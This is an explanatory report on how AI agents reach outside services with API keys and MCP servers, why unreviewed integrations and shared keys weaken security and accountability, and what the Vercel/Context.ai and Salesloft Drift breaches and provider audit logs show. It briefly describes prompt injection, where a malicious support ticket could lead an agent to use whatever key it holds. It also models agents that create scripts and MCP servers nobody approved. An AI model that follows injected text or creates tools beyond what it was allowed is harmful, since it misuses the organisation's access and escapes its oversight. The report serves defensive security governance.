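# Prompt injection and shared API keys in unaudited AI tool integrations

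## How AI tools reach outside services, and what keys they use

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox, look up an order or issue a refund on its own. When an AI assistant appears to do one of these things, ordinary software does the work. That software usually needs a credential, meaning any secret that proves the right to use a service. People often connect AI tools to outside services without a security review, and often with a single credential that many people and programs share.

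An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. An integration is the code, configuration and credentials that connect an AI system to one outside service. It reaches the service through the service's API (application programming interface), which is designed for programs rather than people.

### One request from start to finish

At a hypothetical firm, one employee set up an agent that answers customers' support tickets. The agent needs one key for the language model provider and another for the firm's customer database. Colleagues found the agent useful, and copies of the keys spread. Twelve employees and five scripts (small programs that run unattended), 17 callers in all, now have copies of both keys.

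Customer 412 submits a ticket asking why a parcel is late. Two developer guides, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describe the loop that follows.

1. The agent's software puts together a request. It contains the employee's standing instructions, the text of the ticket and a list of tools the model may use, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The software sends all this to the model provider, with the model key in a header, a part of a web request that travels alongside the content.
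2. The provider checks the key, counts the usage against the firm's account and runs the model on the text.
3. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "look up customer 412". Nothing has happened in the database yet.
4. The integration code reads the tool call, fetches the customer-database key from wherever the firm stores it, attaches the key to a request of its own and sends that request to the database's API.
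5. The database checks the key and returns the record.
6. The integration code sends the record to the model provider in a new request, along with everything from the first round and, once more, the model key in the header.
7. The model either returns another tool call, which starts the cycle again at step 4, or writes the answer to the ticket.

The database key is used only in steps 4 and 5. It does not appear in the instructions, the tool list, the tool call or, unless someone has been careless, the result. The model doesn't need the key because it only names a tool and fills in "412". Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Its model, Claude, receives a tool's description and result, but not the code that runs in between. OpenAI also advises developers to supply in code any value the program already knows, so a refund tool, for instance, can get the order number from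 the program instead of the model.

A model can have access to a service even when the key is not in its input. The code in step 4 attaches the key to any valid tool call. If the model returns "look up customer 413" instead, the code sends the same key with that request, and the database returns the record if the key covers it. Keeping the key out of the model's input makes it harder to steal, but doesn't limit what the model can do with the tools or who can influence its choice of them.

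### What each service receives

The firm's agent uses two kinds of outside API. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model. Ordinary services (mail, code hosting, databases, payments) hold the data and carry out the actions. The two kinds receive very different information.

The model provider receives nearly all of the text. In OpenAI's weather example, the developer sends back the tool definition, the original question, the model's tool call and the tool's output before the model can write its one-sentence forecast. Customer 412's record reaches the firm's model provider in the same way, although the provider has no key to the database. The key that the provider does receive is for using the model, and that use is billed to the firm. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request counts as usage for a particular organisation and project.

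The database receives only a short lookup with a key attached, without the ticket, the instructions or the model's earlier output. Its log can show that somebody with a valid key read record 412 at a certain time. The reason for the lookup is in the text sent to the model provider, which the firm can check later only if its own software or the provider kept a copy.

### Kinds of key

An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account and that a program sends with each request. It typically works for a long time, often until someone revokes it. Both keys in the invented firm are API keys.

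*Managing your personal access tokens*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, explains that a personal access token has its owner's powers, limited by the scopes (the data and actions a credential permits) or permissions the owner has granted it. GitHub's older "classic" tokens can reach every repository (a store of code and its history) that their owner can reach, while its newer fine-grained tokens can be restricted to chosen repositories and particular actions in them. Both kinds stop working when the owner loses access to the resource, so they are poorly suited to an agent that should keep running after an employee leaves the job. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, an identity that belongs to an application.

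OAuth, a standard for delegated access, was designed to let one program use an account at another service without having the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with sharing the password. The outside program has to store it, often in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. The account owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which also shuts out all the others.

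In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a credential with a stated scope and lifetime. It may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service sends only to that server to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. The new token has the same scope or a narrower one. The user can later withdraw the printing service's access without changing her password.

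This improves on passwords and on API keys with no expiry date, but it gives less protection once somebody else has the token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use in the same ways as any other party who has it. The holder does not have to prove anything further, such as control of a separate cryptographic key. OAuth access tokens are commonly bearer credentials, as are API keys and personal access tokens. GitHub's command-line login, for example, prompts for a username and a token but authenticates the person on the token alone.

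For the firm, this means 17 working copies of each key. Each is a shared key, meaning that several people, programs or customers use it and the service records them as one caller. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report from the identity company Okta, defines a secret as shared when more than one user knows or stores it, or when it sits in more than one place, and as static when it is long-lived and rarely replaced. The firm's keys are shared, and if nobody has replaced them since the employee set up the agent, they are close to being static too.

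### MCP servers, and where the key sits

For some years, developers had to rewrite the integration code of step 4 for each framework, the toolkit on which they build agents. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, illustrate the problem with a made-up engineer, Alex, who has a working payment tool in one framework but has to rewrite it for a second and then a third. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications find and call tools, removes most of this work. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and developers now use it very widely.

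An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. A payment company's server, for example, might offer "read the balance" and "issue a refund". The AI application is the host, and within it a small component called an MCP client handles the traffic with each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, and their names and descriptions go into the model's input, as in step 1. The loop then runs as before, with the MCP server carrying out step 4. In the revision that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, every request carries a protocol version and a client identity. In the project's sample request, that identity consists of an application's name and version number, so identifying the person behind the call requires another source, most obviously the credential.

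MCP servers are either local or remote. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes a local server as a process that runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the channels programs on one computer use to pass text to each other. A remote server is a web service. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server typically serves a single client, while a remote server typically serves many.

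A "local" MCP server runs on the user's own machine, but it can still send data elsewhere. A local server for GitHub, for example, sends requests over the internet to GitHub with a user's token attached, and it may also be able to reach that user's files. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, reports a warning from a writer named Traub that people who confuse local programs with remote MCP servers form dangerous misconceptions about what each can access and who can reach it.

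The two forms also take their keys from different places. The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional. Under the specification, a local server that needs credentials should take them from the environment, a set of named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Winterford and colleagues found that on a developer's computer, the user usually opens the host application, the MCP client starts the server, and the server receives the credentials listed in a local configuration file. They describe a GitHub server that stops with an error if the file holds no personal access token. The same desktop application often needs a second key for the model. If the firm's twelve staff each ran the ticket agent this way, the database key would be in twelve configuration files, not counting the scripts.

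The specification recommends OAuth for remote servers. The client sends an access token in a header with every request, and the server must reject any token meant for a different destination. The server may also need its own credential for the service behind it, so one lookup can involve a model key, a token for the MCP server and a database key, each held by a different party.

Sometimes the model provider calls the tool directly. With OpenAI's MCP feature, a developer can include a remote server's address in the model request, along with an OAuth access token if the server requires one. OpenAI's service for hosted agents can also store reusable credentials in a vault. The key still doesn't have to enter the model's input, but the firm has shared it with the model provider, which now also has access to the outside service.

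Then there is the blunt method. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, from a security consultancy, describes tools that let users type a key straight into the chat and rely on the model to pass it to the right server. In that case the model does receive the key, as does whoever runs the model, and the application may save it along with the rest of the conversation. Nothing in the request path requires this. It is a convenience, and it throws away the separation that the other arrangements preserve. (Configuration files have storage problems of their own.)

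### Three separate failures

The hypothetical firm's agent ordinarily works without visible problems, but nobody reviewed its connection to outside services. One employee chose the tools, the keys and their scope, and the firm has no record of those choices.

Many callers also share the tool's keys. In *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?*, OpenAI advises against sharing a personal key even with trusted colleagues, partly because this makes usage harder to track. It directs teams to project keys instead.

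Outsiders can also write text that the agent reads, since anybody can send the firm a ticket. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, notes that an agent reads tool descriptions and resource contents as trusted context before it generates the arguments for its next tool call. This makes prompt injection possible, where text makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give.

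Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unfixed. A security team might review the connection carefully and still approve it with shared keys. Or the firm might issue 17 separate database keys, and a ticket containing malicious instructions could still lead the agent to use whichever key it held.

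## What makes an integration ungoverned

An ungoverned integration, or shadow integration, lacks a recorded owner, a security review, or monitoring by the organisation whose access it uses. Any one of these gaps is enough, and the hypothetical firm's ticket agent has all three. If the firm's customer-database key turned up on a public website, nobody at the firm could look up who answers for the agent, what access somebody agreed to give it, or whether its lookups last week were normal.

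The older term is shadow IT, meaning technology that staff use without the IT department's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes it as mostly well-intentioned, since people adopt tools to get their work done. But approval alone is not enough, because the person who asked for the tool may have left and nobody may have looked at it since. An owner is a named person, still at the organisation, who can explain the integration and switch it off. A review means that someone other than the installer has compared the integration's access with what its job requires. Monitoring means that the organisation collects records of what the integration does and that someone would notice a change, so logs that nobody opens until after a break-in don't count, although they are useful.

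OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "Shadow MCP Servers" as the ninth entry in its Top 10 for MCP, which is still in beta. The entry covers "unapproved or unsupervised deployments" outside an organisation's formal security governance, so an approved server that nobody supervises also counts. Developers, research teams and data scientists often set up such servers for experiments or convenience, with default credentials, permissive settings or unsecured APIs.

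Microsoft's *MCP09*, a guide to applying that entry on its cloud service, adds ownership as a criterion. It recommends blocking any deployment that lacks labels for approval, owner and security-review date. In its invented example, a data science team sets up an internet-facing MCP server for a conference demo, with no authentication and a guessable admin password. Everyone moves on, and three months later an outside researcher finds the server, which holds database credentials for internal systems. The guide also treats internal servers, and servers that an employee's own AI application connects to, as ungoverned if they bypass review and ownership.

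### Borderline cases

Say a firm's security team has approved a desktop AI assistant, and an employee then adds an MCP server for the payroll system to the assistant's configuration file. The firm governs the assistant but not the payroll connection, which has code, a credential and access that the team never reviewed. One product name can cover several integrations. As Canale and Soulis point out, a coding agent may run inside a code editor, start MCP servers and reach its model through an aggregator, a company that resells many models behind one API.

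A reviewer would have had something to look for. The security company Reco examined 500 published MCP servers and, according to Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026), 62% could both read local data and reach the internet. Two in five could run commands on the machine as well. Reco remarks that whoever installed such a tool approved one power and that nobody approved the combination. (These are packages in a public registry, so the percentages describe what is available to install and not what companies run.)

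An AI feature that appears inside approved software is harder to classify. The software has an owner, and its logins may already go to a monitoring system, but the original review covered a product without an agent. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that agents inside workplace software can inherit user permissions, OAuth grants and API access that already have standing approval. No one has to create a new key or log in anywhere new, so nothing prompts another review. The feature is ungoverned until someone reviews it, which may be quick because the software already has an owner.

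A personal AI account becomes an integration only when an employee connects it to the firm's systems. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists personal accounts and embedded AI features among the things that reduce an organisation's visibility and ability to audit. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot under a private login has sent data outside the firm, which may be serious, but the chatbot still has no access to the firm's systems. If the employee connects the same account to the work mailbox, the connection uses the firm's access. The firm's mail system may record that an outside application received permission, but the conversation and whatever the model did with the mail are in an account the firm doesn't control.

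Last, a tool can pass a review and then gain permissions. The second entry in the OWASP list describes temporary or loosely defined permissions that expand over time until agents can do far more than anyone intended. If the security team reviewed the ticket agent when it could only read customer records, and a colleague later gave it permission to issue refunds, the review no longer covers what the agent can do. The review record would reveal this only if it listed the permissions the reviewer accepted as well as the date. Reopening a review for every bug fix would be excessive, but a change in the data or destinations an integration can reach, or in the actions it can take, should count as a new integration.

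### Why older discovery methods miss them

Companies built much of their shadow-IT detection around network traffic. A cloud access security broker, for example, compares traffic logs with a catalogue of known cloud applications. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 entries, but its product "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog", according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Canale and Soulis. This method is suited to detecting an employee who opens an unapproved file-sharing site in a browser.

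It works much less well for a local MCP server, because the server and the AI application exchange messages inside the laptop. *The tools that caught shadow IT can't see MCP sprawl* (2026), from WorkOS, which sells login and access software, concludes that a large share of MCP servers never cross the boundary that older tools watch. That is correct for messages between agent and server, but too broad for servers that send requests to an outside service, such as the local one for GitHub.

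Those requests look ordinary in the traffic log, though. Each appears as an encrypted connection from a developer's laptop to GitHub, and there may be hundreds of those a day. The log doesn't show which program opened the connection or that a model chose the request. An approved application and an unapproved script also look alike if they use the same model provider. Traffic from a laptop on a home network may not pass through the company's equipment, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

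Software inventories have a different weakness: they list installed products, so they can miss a script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer, or an MCP server, which often starts through a general-purpose program such as Python. Canale and Soulis compared two agents on one Windows workstation across six kinds of evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, left traces in all six, including installation records, configuration folders and history. A home-made Python agent that did much the same things left traces in only two, through a connection to the model provider and a command shell it had started.

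Agents can be hard to recognise by behaviour alone. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that downloads and installs software packages. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they act identically and differ only in which service they contact. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, running each five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider, flagged no harmless twins and found every agent in most runs.

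This was one workstation, and the detector had gaps. It caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it missed agents inside a Linux environment on the same Windows machine. It also reads the configuration files that name MCP servers. These files are good evidence because they remain when nothing is running, but the detector reads only those in the user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer declares inside a project folder.

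External scans find only internet-facing servers, so they miss local ones. *Exposed by Design* cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP endpoints exposed on the web as of May 2026 and calls it a lower bound. The paper's own tests confirmed about 640 reachable servers. Of 464 that responded in one run, 193 were unreachable about three days later, so even the visible population changes quickly. Some of the exposed servers presumably have an owner who meant to publish them.

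### How common they are

Reco recently reported that four in five AI tools operate with no IT oversight. According to Lagonsin, the figure is based on anonymised data from Reco's platform at 62 large enterprises in financial services, healthcare, retail and consumer sectors, and telecommunications. A tool counted as governed if IT or security had approved it, and 20% of the AI tools met that definition. By comparison, SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that 79% of all software-as-a-service applications (programs that a supplier runs and customers use online) were authorised.

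The contrast suggests that these companies have working approval processes and that AI tools are bypassing them. Some of the gap may come from which tools Reco counted. According to SC Media, the AI tools include browser extensions and MCP servers, which one person can install in a minute. Non-AI browser extensions might also do badly on the same test. Measuring how much of the gap is due to AI would require comparing AI extensions with other extensions.

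The 80% is also a share of tools, so it doesn't show how many people use each one or what the tools can reach. Approval is only part of governance as defined here, and an approved tool whose owner has left would still pass. Vendor data covers only the activity that the product collects at companies that run it, and it may miss an approval recorded in an email. Reco also sells a remedy for the problem it measures. These limits don't make the figure wrong, but they make it a poor basis for a claim about companies in general. Reco also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. Lagonsin describes a sample of large enterprises, so this number must come from other companies, and Reco's summary does not give their number.

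Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. That figure includes all installations, and somebody had surely approved some of them. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit body, found that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents. The survey figure counts organisations, so a company with one forgotten agent counts the same as a company with hundreds.

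The best available figure from outside the industry comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and 21% had adopted some AI tools. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices or processes for its risks, another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

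The survey gives some indication of how often anyone would be in a position to govern an integration, although it does not count integrations and some of the businesses in the 24% calculation had not started using AI. In the whole sample, 29% of businesses kept a list of critical assets, 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 30% monitored users. These practices apply to IT in general and roughly correspond to an owner record, a review and monitoring for an integration. More than half of the sample were micro businesses, and larger ones did better (48% of large businesses reviewed their immediate suppliers). Each respondent was the person most responsible for cyber security at the business, who could report only the AI use they knew about.

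Employees often hide their use of AI. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

Canale and Soulis argue that the number of unapproved tools could also start to grow by itself. An agent can write a script, schedule it or set up an MCP server, and some of these creations call a model and go on to create others. They write the stock of unapproved creations next month as

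X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

where X(t) is this month's stock and A(t) is the number of employees using an unapproved agent. Each of those employees adds ρ creations a month. A share δ of the stock disappears each month, because the organisation retires it or people abandon it. A share φ of the stock is itself agentic, and each agentic item produces σ new ones a month. If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off. If it is larger, the stock grows exponentially, however few employees there are.

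In their illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ comes to 0.10. With δ at 0.05, the existing stock grows by 5% a month before anyone adds to it. Raising δ to 0.15 stops the growth at 10 creations per employee, which is still ten times the level in their model of ordinary shadow IT. They chose these values to show the possible regimes and know of no measurement of σ, so exponential growth is a possibility that nobody has yet observed. Even without it, an organisation can deliberately retire only what it has found.

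### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, disclosed a break-in that began with an AI tool it had never bought. Vercel and the tool's maker published consistent accounts of the break-in.

Context.ai released AI Office Suite in June 2025. According to the company's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), this was a self-service consumer product, separate from its enterprise product. Users could let AI agents build documents and presentations and, through another outside service, act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's own settings appear to have let that employee give such broad access to the company's Google Workspace, Google's package of business mail, documents and calendars.

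In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, from information Vercel provided and further investigation of its own, that the intruder had probably also taken consumer users' OAuth tokens.

How the intruder first got in is less certain. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the security firm Hudson Rock traced the breach to password-stealing malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in February, apparently after downloads of Roblox cheating tools. Hudson Rock inferred the link because it had no other Context.ai infection on record from before the breach. Context.ai did not mention malware in its statement.

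The attacker needed only a stolen token for the next step, and Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that OAuth grants remain valid after a password change. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into an internal environment and began to list and decrypt customers' environment variables. Vercel has not explained exactly how access to the Google account led to access to its own systems.

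Vercel's customers stored API keys, database passwords and similar secrets in these variables, which are named values in a program's environment. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read its value later, but Trend Micro reports that this setting was off by default. The attacker could read the unmarked variables in the accounts the break-in reached. Vercel told customers to replace those secrets and warned that deleting a project would not help, because a stolen database password would still work.

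Both companies disclosed the break-in on 19 April. One Vercel customer said OpenAI had sent a leaked-key warning on 10 April about a key that existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro notes that this is a single public report and does not prove that Vercel knew of the break-in by then. Vercel at first identified a "limited subset" of customers, then found a small number of further accounts in a wider search of its logs. The search also found a few compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident. Vercel and several partners confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Somebody using the name ShinyHunters offered what they claimed was the stolen data for $2 million, although people linked to recent attacks under that name denied involvement. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

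*Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, attributes the failure to how companies define a third party. Context.ai had no contract with Vercel, went through no supplier checks and appeared in no inventory, yet it could read company data. Forrester would count any outside application with that kind of access as a third party, whether or not anyone pays for it. It also describes the access as "already approved", though the approval came from an employee rather than a company review.

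Monitoring is harder to judge from outside. Vercel used logs of environment-variable reads to work out who was affected, but neither company has said whether anyone at Vercel had noticed the original OAuth grant. Trend Micro reports that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth logs for six months by default. If the employee signed up soon after the product's launch and Vercel used that default, the record of the grant had expired by the time the investigation began.

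Neither company's account involves prompt injection. The attacker used the token directly, so they didn't need to mislead a model. The token wasn't a shared key either, because it represented one employee's grant to one application. This attack would still have worked if Vercel had given every person and program a separate credential and Context.ai had built an agent that ignored all malicious text.

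A review might have led Vercel to refuse the tool or narrow its permissions. It would not have protected Context.ai's servers, and if Vercel had still accepted "Allow All", the intruder would have stolen an equally useful token. An inventory entry would have given Vercel a reason to ask questions in March, when Context.ai knew of the intrusion and was telling the one customer it believed was affected.

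## Shared keys and the loss of individual accountability

Unlike the token stolen in the Vercel case, the hypothetical firm's database key is shared by twelve employees and five scripts, so the database can't distinguish their requests. Having so many copies makes a leak more likely and its source hard to trace. After a leak, the firm will also hesitate to disable the key, because all 17 callers depend on it.

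### Sharing, scope and lifetime

A shared key often has other weaknesses too, but each can occur alone, and each needs a different remedy.

An over-scoped key grants more access than the task requires. Winterford and colleagues found that the remote MCP servers they assessed gave an agent the same access as the user who had authorised it. Suppose an employee who can edit every customer record connects an agent that only needs delivery dates. The agent's token is over-scoped, even if it belongs to one person and one program and expires within an hour.

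One of the firm's scripts might have its own key that can read only delivery dates. If nobody has changed that key in three years, it is long-lived but not shared or over-scoped.

A shared key can also have narrow permissions and a short lifetime, but neither identifies which caller used it. For example, the firm could run a small program that fetches a new read-only token every hour and gives it to all 17 callers. A thief could use each stolen token for at most an hour, but the database would still record all 17 callers as one.

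A supplier may keep many customers' tokens in one place. Even if no customers share a key and each token has sensible permissions, a break-in at the supplier can expose all the tokens at once.

In practice, sharing a key encourages over-scoping, because a key that serves 17 callers needs the permissions of the most demanding one. If one script issues refunds, every copy of the key can be used to issue refunds.

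### Leak arithmetic for 17 callers

Suppose each copy of the database key has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, and the copies leak independently. The key stays secret only if all 17 copies do, which has a probability of 0.98^17, or about 0.71. The shared key therefore leaks with probability

1 − 0.98^17 ≈ 0.29

If the firm issues 17 separate keys instead, the chance that at least one leaks is also 29%, but each leak exposes less. Each caller's connection to the database counts here as one integration, which is compromised if an outsider has a working key for it. A leak of the shared key compromises all 17 integrations, so the expected number compromised per year is 17 × 0.29, or about 4.9. With separate keys it is 17 × 0.02, or 0.34. The 4.9 is an average over years in which either all 17 integrations are compromised (about 29 years in 100) or none are.

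The gap widens as more people ask for a copy of the key. With 34 callers, the shared key has a 50% chance of leaking, and the expected number of compromised integrations rises from 4.9 to 16.9. With separate keys, the expected number only doubles, to 0.68.

The 2% figure is illustrative. The calculation also assumes that every caller has exactly one copy of the key and that all copies are equally exposed. In a real firm, one careless holder can raise the risk considerably. If one script's copy has a 20% chance of leaking and the other 16 stay at 2%, the chance that the shared key leaks is 42%.

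The assumption that copies leak independently is the one most likely to fail, because many copies may sit in the same backup or code repository, where one theft would expose them all. In the middle row below, each copy's 2% chance of leaking is split into a 1% chance of an event that exposes every copy and about a 1% chance that the copy leaks by itself.

| How copies leak | Chance that the shared key leaks | Expected integrations compromised, shared key | Expected integrations compromised, separate keys |
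|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 29% | 4.9 | 0.34 |
| About half from a common cause | 17% | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Always together | 2% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Correlation doesn't change the average for separate keys, but it lowers the shared key's average to the same level. If the firm issues 17 separate keys but stores them all in one file, it gains very little protection against theft of that file.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of separate keys if each of the 17 can read the whole customer database. A thief then needs only one of them, and the chance that an outsider can read everything is still 29%. To reduce the damage, the firm also has to give the keys different permissions. Even if the permissions are identical, separate keys let the firm see which key the thief used and cancel only that one.

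### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an intruder stole many separate tokens from one supplier, a case close to the bottom row of the table. Salesloft, a sales-software company, ran an AI chat agent called Drift that businesses put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support tickets. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections, so an intruder in its cloud environment could reach its customers' Salesforce data. Most customers probably thought of Drift as an ordinary approved app.

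The intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, between March and June 2025, downloading code and adding a guest user, according to Salesloft findings reported by the news site SecurityWeek. From there the intruder reached Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps attributes the move into AWS to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept on GitHub. When CyberScoop reported on the investigation, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either the GitHub account or the AWS environment.

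*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder took large volumes of Salesforce data, then searched it for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. Larsen, an analyst at Google, said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both descriptions can be right, because 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers and the Google figure counts possible victims.

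One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the theft, precise to the second. The intruder first logged in on 12 August with the credential for the Drift integration and spent part of the next two days counting records and studying how the support system worked. On 17 August a bulk job copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The intruder deleted the job twenty-four seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare still reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It also searched the stolen text for credentials and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had evidently pasted into support tickets. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

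Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues widened the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift, because the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft could revoke OAuth connections centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to replace the keys themselves, The Hacker News reported.

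Separate tokens made the theft easier to investigate, though they did not prevent it. Cloudflare could tie the activity to Drift because nothing else was supposed to use that credential. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two other victims, both monitored by the security company Darktrace. In both cases the records showed a login through the Drift application from an unusual network address, followed by bulk queries and a deletion. At one victim the sequence took less than a minute. Darktrace's software proposed disabling the account, but the customer had configured it to wait for human confirmation. Foulger also stresses that the traffic resembled ordinary integration traffic, so the integration's name helped mainly after someone had started investigating.

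### Four questions for an audit trail

An audit trail is a set of records sufficient to show who caused an action, through which program, with what authority and after what input. For an agent's action, the records come from up to four places. The model provider logs the firm's use of the model, and the outside service, such as the customer database, logs the requests it receives. If the firm runs a gateway (a router or tool proxy that applies its own access rules), the gateway keeps a log too. The agent's software may also save a trace, a step-by-step record of its instructions, the text it read, the model's outputs and the tool calls.

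| Record | Which person? | Which program? | Under what authority? | After what input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider log | At best, the user or service account tied to the key | At best, the key or project | Which key, and perhaps who created it | Only if somebody switched on content logging |
| Service log | The account behind the key | A network address and a self-reported program name | The key and its permissions | No |
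| Gateway log | Yes, if each person signs in | Yes, if each program has its own credential | Yes, if it records the rule that allowed the call | Only if it stores content |
| Agent trace | Only if the agent records who started it | Yes, for that agent | The instructions and any approvals it saved | Yes |

A service log can establish that a key was valid and that its permissions covered an export, but not that the employee who ran the export was entitled to do so, because the service has no record of the employee.

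The trace contains the most complete answers, but its coverage is the narrowest because it records only what passed through one agent. If a thief sends the stolen key straight to the database, the trace won't show it. The trace may also be stored on a machine where the agent, or anyone who has taken over the agent, can alter it.

### What model providers record

The large model providers now offer fairly detailed usage figures, but these don't separate callers who share a key. OpenAI's *Usage* reference page lists counts of requests and tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure use), which an administrator can group by project, user, API key and model. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes grouping by key and by workspace, a division for separating projects, at intervals as short as one minute. Anthropic also offers per-person costs for its coding agent. If all 17 use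 one model key, the breakdown by key has one row, and the breakdown by user can show only the user whom the provider associates with that key.

Sharing a project can cause similar trouble. In a 2026 forum post, *Need usage breakdown for deleted API keys for customer billing*, an outside developer wanted to document one client's usage of OpenAI's models. Somebody had deleted the client's key, so it no longer appeared on the usage page. The project total didn't isolate the client's usage either, because a key for other work had been created in the same project.

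OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes an audit log of administrative events, separate from the content of requests and responses. An owner has to enable it, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee to keep the entries permanently. The event types in OpenAI's *Audit Logs* include creating a key, changing a project and logging in, but not calling a model. From these logs, the firm could therefore find out who created the shared key and when, if logging was on at the time, but not who used it on a particular day.

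Anthropic's log similarly records administrative events and actions on resources such as files, but not use of the model, according to *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026). When a program causes a recorded event with an API key, the entry includes the key's ID, the network address and the program's description of itself, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. Anthropic keeps entries for six years, but recording starts only when the customer first enables the feed. An entry that names a user does not prove that the user acted personally, because processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf can appear under that user's name.

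Access to content depends on which product the customer bought. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, companies on Claude Enterprise, where staff sign in individually, can retrieve prompts, responses and tool calls from several kinds of session. On the Claude Platform, where programs call the model with keys, the same interface does not provide prompts or responses. The firm's ticket agent runs on the Claude Platform, so the firm cannot retrieve the agent's prompts or responses through this interface.

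Google's *Data logging and sharing* states that request logging for its Gemini models is on by default for one of its two main interfaces, and for the other in projects created since 26 October 2026. Project owners can turn it off. These logs can preserve the input, which usage figures do not show. But Google's *Logs and datasets* describes a setting that applies to a whole project, so 17 users of one key are still indistinguishable unless something in the logged text identifies the caller.

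AWS does best at identifying callers. Its Bedrock service, which offers models from several companies, always captures the caller's identity, according to *IAM principal attribution*, although the resulting cost reports are no finer than daily. The usefulness of that identity depends on how the caller logged in. Examples on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, show an email address for somebody who signed in through their employer's login system, but only a generated key name for somebody who used a Bedrock API key. AWS's activity log also distinguishes long-lived user credentials from temporary ones, according to *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*.

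Since May 2026, customers have also been able to tag requests on all of Bedrock's main model interfaces with a team or project name, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026). The tags appear in invocation logs, which the customer must enable. The firm's 17 callers could use them to label their requests while sharing a credential. This would help divide the bill, but the tags would be weak evidence in a theft because the caller chooses them and a thief can copy them as easily as the key.

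### An export nobody can explain

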